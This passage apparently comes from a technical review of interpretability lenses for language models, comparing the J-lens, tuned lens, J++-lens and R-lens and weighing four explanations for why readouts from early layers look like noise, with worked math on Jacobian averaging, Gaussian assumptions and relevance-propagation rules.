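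Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the name "workspace", had asked for a test of this kind. They argue that information enters the brain's workspace through ignition, a sudden all-or-none amplification. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they originally wrote that the J-lens work had not shown ignition. They proposed showing a model an image at different contrasts and checking whether the J-space switched on at a threshold while earlier layers responded gradually. After Gurnee and colleagues added the blending analysis, Dehaene and Naccache described the initial layers as representing the ambiguity and the later ones as moving quickly to one of the possibilities.

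However, changing the contrast varies the amount of evidence for one thing, while blending varies which of two things the evidence favors. The blending result shows that the model chooses between countries, but not that a concept needs a minimum strength to enter the workspace layers. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

Open models show a similar effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer of Qwen2 and OLMo models and measured how far the final hidden state moved as the blend shifted from one prompt to the other. For unrelated prompts, the final state barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. Models learn this pattern in training, since the final state moved almost linearly in untrained models.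 The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

The main experiment measured only the end of the model, so it cannot show where the jump arises. But blending states after the seventh of 28 layers in Qwen2-1.5B still produced a jump, though a smoother one. At least some of the sharpening in that model must therefore happen after that layer, which is consistent with the result for Sonnet 4.5.

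### What a gradual response leaves open

An early layer can respond gradually to a blend and still be readable. Suppose it represents France as (1, 0), Japan as (0, 1), and a blend of 70 percent France and 30 percent Japan as (0.7, 0.3). A lens that scores France by the first number and Japan by the second would rank France first for the blend and read the pure states perfectly. The experiment shows when the model resolves an ambiguity, but "France" in ordinary text is not blended with anything, so the model has no such ambiguity to resolve.

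The projection share could also miss a small concept signal. The skip connections carry the input vector forward, and that vector changes in exact proportion to α. Suppose an early layer adds a direction that means "France" whenever α is above 0.5, at right angles to the difference between the input vectors. If this direction accounts for 10 percent of the squared distance between the two pure states, then

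share(α) = 0.9 α + 0.1 × (1 if α > 0.5, otherwise 0)

Going from 0.1 to 0.9 would take a change in α of 0.78, compared with 0.80 if the layer had added nothing, and the difference would be hard to see on a plot. The sharp switch at 38 percent might therefore mark the depth where such signals become large compared with the copied input, rather than where they first appear. Subtracting the blended input vector from each hidden state before measuring the share would help to distinguish these possibilities.

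In the first layers, neither country ranked highly in the J-lens readout. A few layers later, the countries began to appear for unblended inputs, but not for ambiguous ones. By 38 percent of depth, they appeared even for the most ambiguous blends.

The early J-lens can sometimes recover a word from the input, as it did with "suitcase" in the picture description. This counts against the claim that early layers contain nothing word-like. It also makes the absence of "Mars" from early readouts more informative, because the lens can detect some concepts at those depths. But it does so only slightly, since recovering a word from the input is much easier than detecting one that the model has to infer.

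### A strong version and a weak version

Early layers hold information about concepts that the text names, so the strong version of the second view, that they hold no information about concepts, is wrong for those concepts. The input vector for "France" already identifies France. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state after layer 2 contains enough information about "poor" for later layers to rebuild the word in a run that began with "error".

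Busigin and Pinter also trained a linear probe on these early states to predict whether the model would successfully join a word's pieces. It scored 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in natural text, where 0.5 is chance. The copying experiment is better evidence that the word itself is present, because the probe predicts only whether the joining will work, not which word will result.

The strong version is more plausible for concepts that the model has to infer. The model had to infer "Mars", while "France", "poor" and the dog in the photograph given to GLM-5.2 all came from the input. The word-joining and blending experiments do not show that an inferred concept exists in the first third of a model. *R-Lens* poses the main challenge, because it reports early readouts of relevant concepts that the J-lens misses.

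The weak version of this view is that early layers hold information about concepts, but not yet in a format that the model can output or reuse. A reusable format for "France" would be one direction that represents the country whether the text names it or only describes it. Later layers could then use that direction to name the country, its capital or its language. An early state might instead record only that the current token is "France", or that "Eiffel" came just before "Tower".

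Even the workspace layers of Sonnet 4.5 can hold information without such a format, as they do with line length and past tense. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for past tense and removed the J-lens directions from it. Passages in the past tense raised the probe's score by about six standard deviations, yet "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. When they told the model to imagine that a passage had a property it lacked, such as a different tense, the property's name typically rose in the J-lens by several standard deviations, while the probe's score barely changed. Sonnet 4.5 therefore has at least two ways to represent the same property, and the J-lens detects only one of them. If early layers mostly use the other way, their J-lens readouts would be noisy no matter how much information the layers held.

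Some evidence also suggests that more of the model begins to use the readable format near 38 percent of depth. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their matching of MLP neurons' weights with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into a large set of features. They sorted these directions into six equal groups by how sharply the J-lens linked each one to a few tokens, then matched them to the neurons' input weights. Early in the workspace layers, the best match was in the most word-like group for up to 42 percent of neurons and in the least word-like group for 6 percent, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. However, the sorting relies on the J-lens, so if the lens fails in early layers, the groups there mean little.

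The evidence favors the weak version for concepts that the text names, but it doesn't yet rule out the strong version for inferred concepts. The weak version can be hard to distinguish from the first view, since both allow early layers to hold information that a lens decodes incorrectly. They differ on whether a concept has a consistent direction in those layers. If an early layer represents France in the same way for "France" and for "the country whose capital is Paris", a fixed map could translate that direction into the word. If the two representations have nothing in common until later layers combine them, there is no single early "France" direction to translate.

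## Third view: one fixed linear map cannot stand in for the remaining layers

Even if an early layer represents France by the same direction in every text, later layers may use that direction differently depending on the rest of the text. They might turn it into "Paris" in a sentence about capitals and into "French" in one about languages. A lens replaces all these later layers with one matrix, which stays the same for every text. According to the third view, the more layers the matrix replaces, the worse it approximates them, and in the first third of the model the approximation is too poor to produce sensible words.

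### Adding updates does not make a network linear

The final vector is the hidden state plus all later updates, and people sometimes conclude from this sum that the residual stream is linear. Hewitt argues in the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the sum guarantees very little. If someone adds a vector v to an early hidden state, every later layer computes its update from a different input, so the final vector does not simply move by v. For a single layer, the result is

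h + v + F(h + v)

and F(h + v) can be very different from F(h). Suppose a layer adds ten times whatever part of a number exceeds 1. Starting from 0, an increase of 1 moves the output by 1, but an increase of 2 moves it by 12.

Hewitt attributes most of the nonlinearity to the MLP blocks and normalization. Hewitt also points out that a network without skip connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its final vector can be written as a sum of all layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the rest. Skip connections may still make it easier for training to find nearly linear solutions, but only experiments can show whether a lens works at a given depth.

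### A matrix that is exact for one text

An exact matrix does exist for a single text. Golden constructs it in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* by freezing every nonlinear part of the model at its value for that text.

The same trick works on x² if we write it as x · x and freeze the first factor at 3. This leaves multiplication by 3, which gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3 but gives 9.3 instead of 9.61 at x = 3.1. The ordinary derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts changes better. It puts the increase in x² from x = 3 to x = 3.1 at 0.6, close to the true 0.61. But multiplying x = 3 by 6 gives 18, twice the true value of x².

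Golden froze the gates, normalization and attention weights of open models with up to 14 billion parameters. This gave one matrix per input token, and together the matrices reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian, used in the same way, gave an output far from the correct one. But the matrices fail even for inputs close to the one they were computed from.

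The J-lens also multiplies the whole hidden state by ordinary derivatives, which can scale some quantities more than others. A quantity that the later layers pass through unchanged keeps its correct size, but one that they square comes out twice as large as it should be, and one that they cube comes out three times as large. Normalization would remove the error if everything were scaled equally, but it can't correct these unequal errors. The lens can therefore get the proportions wrong even when its Jacobian is computed on the same text it is applied to.

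### One kind of question at a time

A linear map can also be fitted to a group of similar texts, rather than to a single text or all texts. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted a separate linear map for each of 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B, such as the one from a country to its capital. Each map used the average Jacobian at eight example subjects, plus a constant vector. The maps gave the same answer as the model 87.5 percent of the time for capitals, but 7.5 percent of the time for the name of a person's father.

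So a fixed map can replace the remaining layers well for some questions and hardly at all for others. But the failures need not come from nonlinearity. Rohweder and colleagues also built a lens from the prompt "{} is known for", which they filled in with names and which doesn't specify the relation. They scored how highly this lens ranked the model's answers. Across the 28 relations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the fitted maps' success. The maps therefore tend to work when the subject's hidden state already carries information about the answer. A map from a person to their father may fail because the hidden state does not yet contain the father's name, which is the second view's explanation. Nonlinearity may still play a part, because the maps for fathers and mothers did even worse than the score predicted.

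These maps also include a constant vector, which the J-lens leaves out. The constant is the model's average output for the example subjects. Without a correction it dominates, so the map gives much the same answer for every subject. Rohweder and colleagues therefore scaled up the part that depends on the subject, by as much as five times for some relations. The J-lens avoids this problem by omitting the constant, but J h is then not an estimate of the final vector.

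### When the average Jacobian is the best linear map

Yan and colleagues worked out when the average Jacobian is the best matrix to use. Let f(h) be the model's final vector, averaged over the current position and all later ones, for a hidden state h. As in the earlier formula for the best affine map, the least-squares slope is

W = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The J-lens averages slopes instead of fitting this matrix. The average equals the fitted matrix if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve.

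To see why, let p(h) be the density of hidden states, meaning how common each one is. Take one entry f_i of the final vector and one entry h_j of the hidden state. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

average of ∂f_i/∂h_j = ∫ (∂f_i/∂h_j) p dh = −∫ f_i (∂p/∂h_j) dh

This requires f_i p to shrink to zero far from the center. Since ∂p/∂h_j equals p times the derivative of log p, the right-hand side is also an average over hidden states. For the whole matrix,

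J = −average of f(h) s(h)ᵀ, where s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

This is the Stein identity, and it holds for any smooth density that meets the condition. The vector s(h), called the score, points toward more common hidden states. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, log p is a constant minus ½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), so the score is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives

J = average of f(h) (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹ = W

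For the function h³, the average slope and the least-squares slope are equal when h follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope at h is 3h², which averages to 3, and the least-squares slope is the average of h × h³, which is also 3.

Gurnee and colleagues use the same identity in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to motivate a variant of the J-lens for words that span several tokens. They note that the assumptions don't hold exactly, because activations are not Gaussian and the output depends on more than one hidden state. The second problem also affects Yan and colleagues' argument. In a real model, the same vector at one position can lead to different final vectors, depending on the other positions. Writing the final vector as f(h) hides this dependence, which is what the third view is about.

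### Curvature and non-Gaussian states

Yan and colleagues identify two errors in the J-lens, one of which comes from curvature. In the h³ example, the best line has a slope of 3 and accounts for 60 percent of the variance in h³. No linear map can capture the other 40 percent. If a second layer cubes the result again, the output is h⁹, and the best line accounts for less than 3 percent of its variance. Real layers curve far less than this because skip connections carry most of the signal unchanged, but their curvature can also build up over dozens of layers.

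The other error arises when hidden states are not Gaussian. Suppose h is always very close to either −1 or 1, each half of the time. A line with a slope of 1 now fits h³ almost perfectly. The average slope is still about 3, because h² is close to 1 at both values. A good linear map exists here, but averaging derivatives gives a different one. Yan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap:

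W − J = average of (f(h) − f̄) r(h)ᵀ

Here f̄ is the average of f(h), and r(h) is the difference between the actual score and the score of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

One estimate of the total error adds the squared curvature error to the squared size of the slope error, W − J. Strictly, this sum is correct only if the hidden states vary equally in every direction. A wrong slope adds more error along directions where the hidden states vary more, so W − J should be weighted by their covariance. In models with a few outlier dimensions, this weighting could change the total considerably.

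Yan and colleagues estimated both errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both were smaller for starting layers closer to the output, and the error they measured directly followed the same trend as the theoretical total. They conclude that the two errors explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

The trend fits the third view, but it also fits the others. Any approximation should improve as fewer layers remain, whether or not early layers hold anything readable. Also, a large error in reproducing the final vector need not make a readout noisy. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens is the worst lens at matching the model's output but the best at finding intermediate concepts. An error that grows steadily with distance from the final layer does not explain why readouts are sensible at 45 percent of depth and junk at 30 percent.

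The tuned lens helps to separate the two errors. It can be trained to any matrix, so the non-Gaussian error does not affect it. If that error alone were obscuring word-like content, the tuned lens should have recovered some of that content, but its matrix stayed close to the identity in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The remaining possible reasons for this are curvature, missing content or the limits of the lens's training.

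### How much the Gaussian assumption matters

Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian argument because outlier dimensions and massive activations make transformer hidden states far from Gaussian. The Stein identity can still hold for such states, but the least-squares slope no longer follows from it.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, raise a problem for the identity itself. The hidden states a model produces seem to lie on a thin surface within the residual stream, so they have no smooth density over the whole space. The least-squares slope depends only on states that occur and the outputs they lead to. A Jacobian also measures how the output would change if a state moved off the surface, which the model's behavior on real text doesn't determine.

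A circle is enough to show the difference. Suppose every hidden state is a point (x, y) at distance 1 from the origin, spread evenly around the circle. Add the function

g(x, y) = x (x² + y² − 1)

to the model's output. On the circle, g is always 0, so no output changes and neither does the least-squares slope. But the gradient of g on the circle is (2x², 2xy), which averages to (1, 0), so the average Jacobian does change. Mackey and colleagues prove a general version: unless some direction lies along the surface almost everywhere, a smooth function with exactly the same outputs on the surface can have any average Jacobian at all.

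Training restricts what real models do off the surface, and this off-surface behavior is informative. In three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Mackey and colleagues split each Jacobian into a part along the surface and a part pointing off it. Contrary to their expectations, a J-lens built only from the part along the surface did substantially worse than the full one. Relative to the full Jacobian, the part along the surface canceled more between texts in later layers than in earlier ones. So cancellation in this part can't explain why early layers are noisier, and much of the J-lens's success must come from something other than approximating the least-squares map.

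### What survives averaging

Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account of what the average keeps. Take a direction v of length 1 and push hidden states along it in many texts, recording the response in the final vector at each later position. The length of J v, which is the strength of the direction in the lens, is then a product of three factors:

strength = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

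- Magnitude is the average length of the response over all texts and positions.
- Lag coherence compares responses at different positions in the same text. It is 1 if the response always points the same way and near 0 if, for example, it reverses at every token.
- Context coherence is the measure of agreement between texts introduced earlier, taken here after averaging over positions within each text.

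Each coherence is the length of an average divided by the average length of the vectors being averaged. The intermediate lengths cancel when the factors are multiplied, so the formula is exact and needs no Gaussian assumption. A direction with a magnitude of 10, a lag coherence of 0.5 and a context coherence of 0.02 has a strength of 0.1. A direction with a magnitude of 1 and both coherences equal to 0.9 has a strength of 0.81. The lens gives the second direction about eight times as much weight, although the first has ten times the effect on the model's output.

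Very small coherences can do this even when the responses are not completely unrelated. The squared length of an average of vectors is the average dot product over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. For responses of length 1 from N texts, with an average cosine similarity of c between different texts, the average has length

√(c + (1 − c)/N)

With 1,000 texts and c = 0.01, the result is about 0.10. A response that is identical in every text keeps its full length of 1. The formula also separates what the texts have in common from what is left over by chance:

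| Number of texts | Shared part | Chance part | Length of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Averaging over more texts makes the average more accurate, but it can't raise the shared part above 0.10, because the model's response really differs from text to text.

A loss of this kind is harmless if it affects every direction equally, since normalization removes overall scale. It produces noise only if the directions that hold the text's content lose more than the others. Suppose the Jacobian leaves two numbers unchanged in half of all texts and reverses the sign of the second in the other half. Neither Jacobian loses any information about the numbers, but their average keeps the first and deletes the second. If the second number distinguishes "Mars" from "Venus", the lens loses that distinction, although the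 model can use it in every text.

The opposite can also happen. Ostrow and colleagues construct a set of Jacobians that each amplify some directions far more than others, but because the favored directions are randomly shuffled from text to text, their average amplifies all directions equally. The spectrum of J is therefore an unreliable guide to the spectra of the individual Jacobians. Random shuffling of this kind would not produce the collapse of the early token directions in Sonnet 4.5, though selective cancellation could.

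### A controlled test and four open models

Ostrow and colleagues tested context coherence in a small two-layer transformer. They trained it to predict tokens that depend on three hidden binary variables. One variable always appeared in the text with its true value, another was reversed an eighth of the time, and the third was reversed half the time. The preceding token always showed whether a value was reversed, so the model could recover the true value, but it had to interpret the same observation in opposite ways depending on context.

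The J-lens ranked the three variables in the order the theory predicts, and the consistently displayed variable was strongest. This is the most direct evidence that a lens can underweight a variable because the variable's effect depends on context. The results were noisier than those for the other two factors, and the variable reversed half of the time kept much more coherence than the theory predicts. The transformer may have learned to correct some of the reversals in a way that depends less on context.

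Ostrow and colleagues tested the full language models Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They fitted a J-lens on Wikipedia articles, took its 50 strongest directions, and measured the three factors on news articles, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. All three factors declined steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest, most steeply in the largest model. In every model, the directions were more coherent than random ones. Three other methods for finding important directions in the hidden states produced no such clear order.

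This shows that coherence found on one kind of text carries over to others, but it is weaker evidence about what the lens misses. The strongest directions of J are by definition those with the largest product of the three factors, so their high values are not surprising. Showing that the lens loses content would require finding low coherence in directions known to hold a concept.

The bigger limitation is that these measurements, like the spectra, started from the middle block of each model, so applying the results to the first third is an inference. It is reasonable because an early hidden state passes through more attention blocks, where the rest of the text can change its effect. Yan and colleagues also found that Jacobians are largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, so weak effects probably don't explain the early noise. If the third view is right, context coherence or lag coherence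 should be much lower at 20 percent of depth than at 50 percent. Running the same procedure from an earlier block would test this directly.

### A few pairs of positions carry most of the energy

J averages over pairs of positions as well as texts. For a source position t and a target position t′, Yan and colleagues define the Jacobian energy as the squared size of the matrix that links them:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)‖²

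In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs held most of the energy in each layer, and the energy became more concentrated with depth. The strongest pairs formed two patterns. In one, the source and target were the same position or close neighbors. In the other, one position influenced many later ones or received influence from many earlier ones.

Yan and colleagues suspected that the many weak pairs mostly add noise, so they rebuilt the lens from only the strongest ones. They scored each version by counting the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens. All versions used the same 200 passages.

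| Pairs kept | Average of six tasks | Two-step questions | Multilingual | Arithmetic | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 14.40 |
| Top 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 | 38.53 | 12.56 | 15.69 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 19.03 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 | 47.38 | 18.26 | 19.25 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 | 31.56 | 11.82 | 15.73 |

Keeping the top 10 to 20 percent raised the average score by about 18 percent. The removed pairs hold little energy, but removing them can still change J, because energy is a squared quantity and J averages the matrices themselves. If a fifth of the pairs are ten times as large as the others, the others hold 4 percent of the energy but 29 percent of the total size.

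The improvement shows that the choice of what to average affects the readout, but it is limited evidence about early noise. Two-step questions, which require a concept like "Mars", did not benefit. The score also pools all layers, so the gains could come entirely from the middle of the model. In early layers the energy is spread over more pairs, so a filter that keeps the same number of pairs in every layer discards more of the total there.

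Yan and colleagues also tried to separate the two patterns. A lens built only from pairs with the same source and target scored 17.07, and one built from all other pairs scored 15.02. The unfiltered lens scored higher than both, at 18.71, so intermediate concepts reach the readout through both kinds of pairs.

### Whether more text would remove the noise

On the third view, early readouts are bad because of what the average converges to, but they could also be bad because the average has not converged yet. In the table above, the chance part is three times as large as the shared part with 10 texts and a third as large with 1,000. If the similarity between texts were smaller, the chance part could still be larger than the shared part with 1,000 texts.

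Gurnee and colleagues tested variants of their estimator on Sonnet 4.5. They varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000 and compared the mean with the median of each matrix entry, because the Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed and a few extreme texts can distort a mean. They also tried measuring the effect at the last layer instead of the second-to-last, holding the attention weights fixed, and counting only effects on the same position. The results were fairly consistent. Using the mean and measuring at the second-to-last layer was slightly better for finding intermediate concepts, and holding attention fixed could make the directions more effective in ablation tests.

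This evidence doesn't rule out sampling noise in the early layers, because the score counts a concept found at any layer. If 10 sequences are enough in the workspace layers, responses there must be fairly similar from text to text. Responses in the early layers could vary more, so those layers could need far more data. That would be consistent with *JLence*, which got cleaner early readouts from a larger sample.

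The collapse of the early token directions in Sonnet 4.5 is some evidence against pure sampling noise, because noise left over from a thousand unrelated texts should point in many directions. A few texts with very large Jacobians could still produce a narrow subspace. Using the median would guard well against this, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report separate early-layer results for the median.

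A better test would fit two lenses on different texts and compare them at 10, 20 and 30 percent of depth. For Olmo 3 7B, two such lenses agreed closely at about 63 percent of depth. If they also agree near the input but their output is still meaningless, fitting them on more text will not help. If they disagree there, part of the early noise comes from estimation error, which is much easier to fix than nonlinearity.

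### Better fixed matrices

If averaging over unlike positions is the problem, sorting them first should help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey do this in the J++-lens, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026). The lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages into one matrix. The weights are chosen so that the lens finds known intermediate concepts, and clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights.

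According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the J++-lens gives better readouts than the J-lens, but the reason is hard to isolate because the J++-lens also uses labeled examples and a modified backward pass. It still ends up with a single matrix, so its success would show that the plain average is a poor choice but wouldn't show that one matrix is too few. A better test of the third view would keep the eight matrices separate and choose among them according to the hidden state. If one map can't stand in for the remaining layers, the eight maps should give much clearer readouts of early layers than any single matrix made by combining them.

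Some fixed matrices can decode concepts from early layers. The J-lens for GLM-5.2 could distinguish "dog" from "grass" at 15 percent of depth. In an example from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, the R-lens, also one matrix per layer, gave "Japan" for the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not do so until layer 14. A fixed map can therefore decode concepts like these even though the remaining layers are nonlinear, so when the J-lens misses them, there must be another reason, such as how it computes or averages its derivatives.

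## Fourth view: errors in the backward pass hide readable concepts

In August 2026, the developers of the R-lens argued that errors in the backward pass corrupt early readouts. This pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together, starting from the output. In their view, an early hidden state can already represent a word like "Japan" in a form that a fixed matrix could decode, but errors accumulate during the multiplication and make the computed matrix inaccurate. The R-lens is a J-lens with a few derivatives changed.

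These errors arise because a lens applies derivatives to a whole hidden state instead of a small change, not because of arithmetic mistakes. Yan and colleagues blame curvature and non-Gaussian hidden states, while the R-lens's developers look for the problem in particular operations inside each layer and repair those.

### Three changes to the derivatives

The repairs come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's predictions. It divides an output, such as the score of one token, among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and so on. The shares at each step should add up to the amount being divided, a requirement called conservation.

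The simplest way to compute a share is to multiply an input by its derivative. If y = 2a + 3b, with a = 5 and b = 1, the shares are 10 and 3, which add up to y. In nonlinear operations, the shares can add up to the wrong total. The table shows this for three operations found in most current models.

| Operation | Actual output | Derivative times input | With the R-lens rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
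| SiLU of 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| SiLU of −2 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.24 |
| Multiplying 3 by 4 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

The R-lens rule for normalization treats the root-mean-square size as a constant during the backward pass, which leaves only the division of (2, 2) by 2.

The SiLU activation function multiplies its input z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. The ordinary derivative includes how σ(z) changes with z. The rule holds σ(z) fixed, so it treats SiLU as multiplication by a constant. For an input of −2, the ordinary derivative has the wrong sign.

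The last rule applies to gated MLP blocks, which multiply the outputs of two branches. Ordinary derivatives attribute the full product to each branch, so the total is twice what it should be. The R-lens instead attributes half of the product to each branch.

With all three rules in place, multiplying an MLP block's matrix for a given text by the hidden state it was computed from gives exactly what the block adds. This result depends on using the rules together. If the gate branch receives 2 and the other branch 3, the neuron outputs about 5.3, but the backward pass with only the normalization rule would give 11.8, more than twice as much. Such errors multiply across blocks. If every gated block doubled a signal's contribution, a route through five of them would get 32 times its proper weight compared with a route along the skip connections.

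*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), the source of the R-lens's rules, provides the best independent evidence that ordinary derivatives can mislead this badly. Its experiments used 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving an object to another, with the two names swapped within each pair. Activation patching copies a component's activations from one prompt's run into the other's and measures how the output changes. This is accurate but slow, so researchers often estimate the change from gradients.

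For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, while relevance-based estimates had a correlation of 0.956. The relevance-based estimates also did better in the other seven models, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. GPT-2's MLP blocks have no gates, so splitting credit between branches cannot explain the difference there. This supports the premise of the fourth view, but only for one task and for pairs of nearly identical texts, whereas a lens has to work with derivatives averaged over unrelated texts.

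The R-lens does not change the backward pass through attention, although *RelP* includes a rule that holds attention weights constant. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary derivatives can break conservation in attention too, because a hidden state affects both the attention weights and the information they are applied to. The full R-lens matrix therefore may not reproduce the final vector exactly, even on a single text. In Sonnet 4.5, holding attention fixed made little difference to J-lens readouts, so this omission may not matter much.

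### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. The R-lens's developers applied their rules to all the routed experts and held the router's weights fixed, so the backward pass ignores how a change in the hidden state would alter the choice of experts. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which carries a matrix between layers instead of a single vector, they also froze the coefficients that mix the matrix's parts.

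They also multiplied the shared expert's contribution by a constant, trying several values, but this change has a weaker justification. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the released lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B multiply the shared expert's gradient by 4 because those versions gave the best readouts. Conservation does not justify a factor of 4, and the shares no longer add up when it is applied. The released lens for a third mixture-of-experts model, with 122 billion parameters, uses only the three basic rules.

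None of these changes affects the model's own output. The release pairs each R-lens with a J-lens fitted to the same 25 passages, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing lenses from different projects.

### Why the normalization rule may matter

The zero in the first row of the table follows from the purpose of normalization, which is to remove scale. Write the normalized state as

n(h) = h / r(h), where r(h)² = ‖h‖²/d + ε

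Here d is the number of entries in h, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling h almost exactly doubles r(h), so n(h) barely changes. For a small change δ in the hidden state,

change in n ≈ (1/r) [δ − h ⟨h, δ⟩ / (d r²)]

The second term comes from the change in r. If δ points along h itself, with δ = h, the two terms nearly cancel:

change in n ≈ (h/r) × (ε/r²)

With r = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the normalized state remains. Ali and colleagues proved the equivalent result for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, and called the loss "relevance collapse". They fixed it by holding the denominator constant, which removes the second term and leaves δ/r.

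The consequences for the J-lens can be derived from the same formula, although the R-lens's developers do not present this derivation or test it. The next block reads only the normalized state, so making h slightly longer changes almost nothing in what the block computes. If D is the block's Jacobian on this text, then

(I + D) h ≈ h

The model actually computes h + F(h). Suppose h represents "sushi" and the block adds "Japan". A lens that skipped the block using the Jacobian computed on this text would return "sushi" without "Japan", just as the logit lens would. Later blocks reduce the problem because, once the first block has added its update, lengthening h changes the ratio of h to that update, which can change the later blocks' outputs.

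The J-lens does not use the text's own Jacobian, however. It averages Jacobians from many other texts, each of which removes the direction of a different hidden state, so the cancellation is only partial. If r is the same in every text and e is the hidden state scaled to length 1, the average derivative of normalization is

(1/r) (I − average of e eᵀ)

If the hidden states pointed evenly in all directions of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, this would reduce each direction by only 0.02 percent. If they all had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one common direction, this would reduce that direction to 19 percent of its strength and barely affect the others. Because every text shares that component, it carries no information about a particular text, and losing it might even improve the readout.

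The loss could still do damage if a block uses a concept only in certain texts. Suppose the neurons that turn "sushi" into "Japan" respond only when sushi is mentioned. Only texts that mention sushi contribute this route to the average, and those are the texts in which normalization suppresses the "sushi" direction. If that direction has a cosine similarity of a with the hidden state, the first block's response to it keeps a fraction

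1 − a²

of its strength. This is 19 percent for a = 0.9 but 91 percent for a = 0.3. Early hidden states are still close to the input vector of the current token, so a may be large there and fall as other layers add their updates. That would make the cancellation worst in early layers, where the J-lens fails. Fitting a lens without the normalization rule but with the other two would show how much this effect matters in practice.

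### Recovering known concepts

The developers tested the lenses on five kinds of prompts, each with a known concept to find: two-step questions, questions in other languages, short passages that suggest an unnamed idea, misspelled words, and the first lines of rhyming couplets. One passage describes a woman who can't buy groceries without strangers pointing their phones at her, and the concept is "fame". They dropped any two-step or foreign-language question that the model couldn't answer. A lens succeeded at a layer if the concept was among its top ten tokens.

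The R-lens beat the J-lens in every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, whether the developers averaged over all layers or only the first half. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

The trend with size is hard to interpret. If the DeepSeek lens in this comparison was the released version, it had a constant chosen for good readouts, whereas the J-lens had none. Tuning that constant cannot explain the whole improvement, because the dense models have no such constant and all but the smallest of them improved. A larger model may also benefit more because errors can build up over more layers, or because it encodes more associations for a lens to find.

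Part of the R-lens's advantage over the J-lens may also come from the small amount of fitting text. The released R-lenses and their paired J-lenses used 25 passages, while *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a thousand sequences for Sonnet 4.5. If a few texts have unusually large gradients, 25 passages may be too few for a stable J-lens at early layers. The R-lens rules could reduce these extremes, in which case part of the advantage would disappear with more data. Comparing an R-lens fitted to 25 passages with a J-lens fitted to a thousand would test this.

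The averages are also weak evidence about the first third of the model, because they cover the whole first half, including layers between 33 and 50 percent of depth, where the J-lens already works in several models. The individual examples are more informative about very early layers.

| Token where the lens was applied | Word in the readout | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
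| "Jordan", after "Michael" | "basketball" | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst", a typing error | "against" | First at layer 4 | Never |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | First around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000th |

The eight models with released lenses have between 32 and 64 layers, so layer 2 is within the first 7 percent of depth in all of them. In a passage that briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, "physicists" was among the R-lens's top ten tokens from about layer 6 to layer 17 but never appeared in the J-lens's top ten. Usually, however, the same concept does appear in the J-lens's output at a later layer. The developers therefore recommend the R-lens mainly for following a computation from layer to layer, and less for checking whether a concept appears at all.

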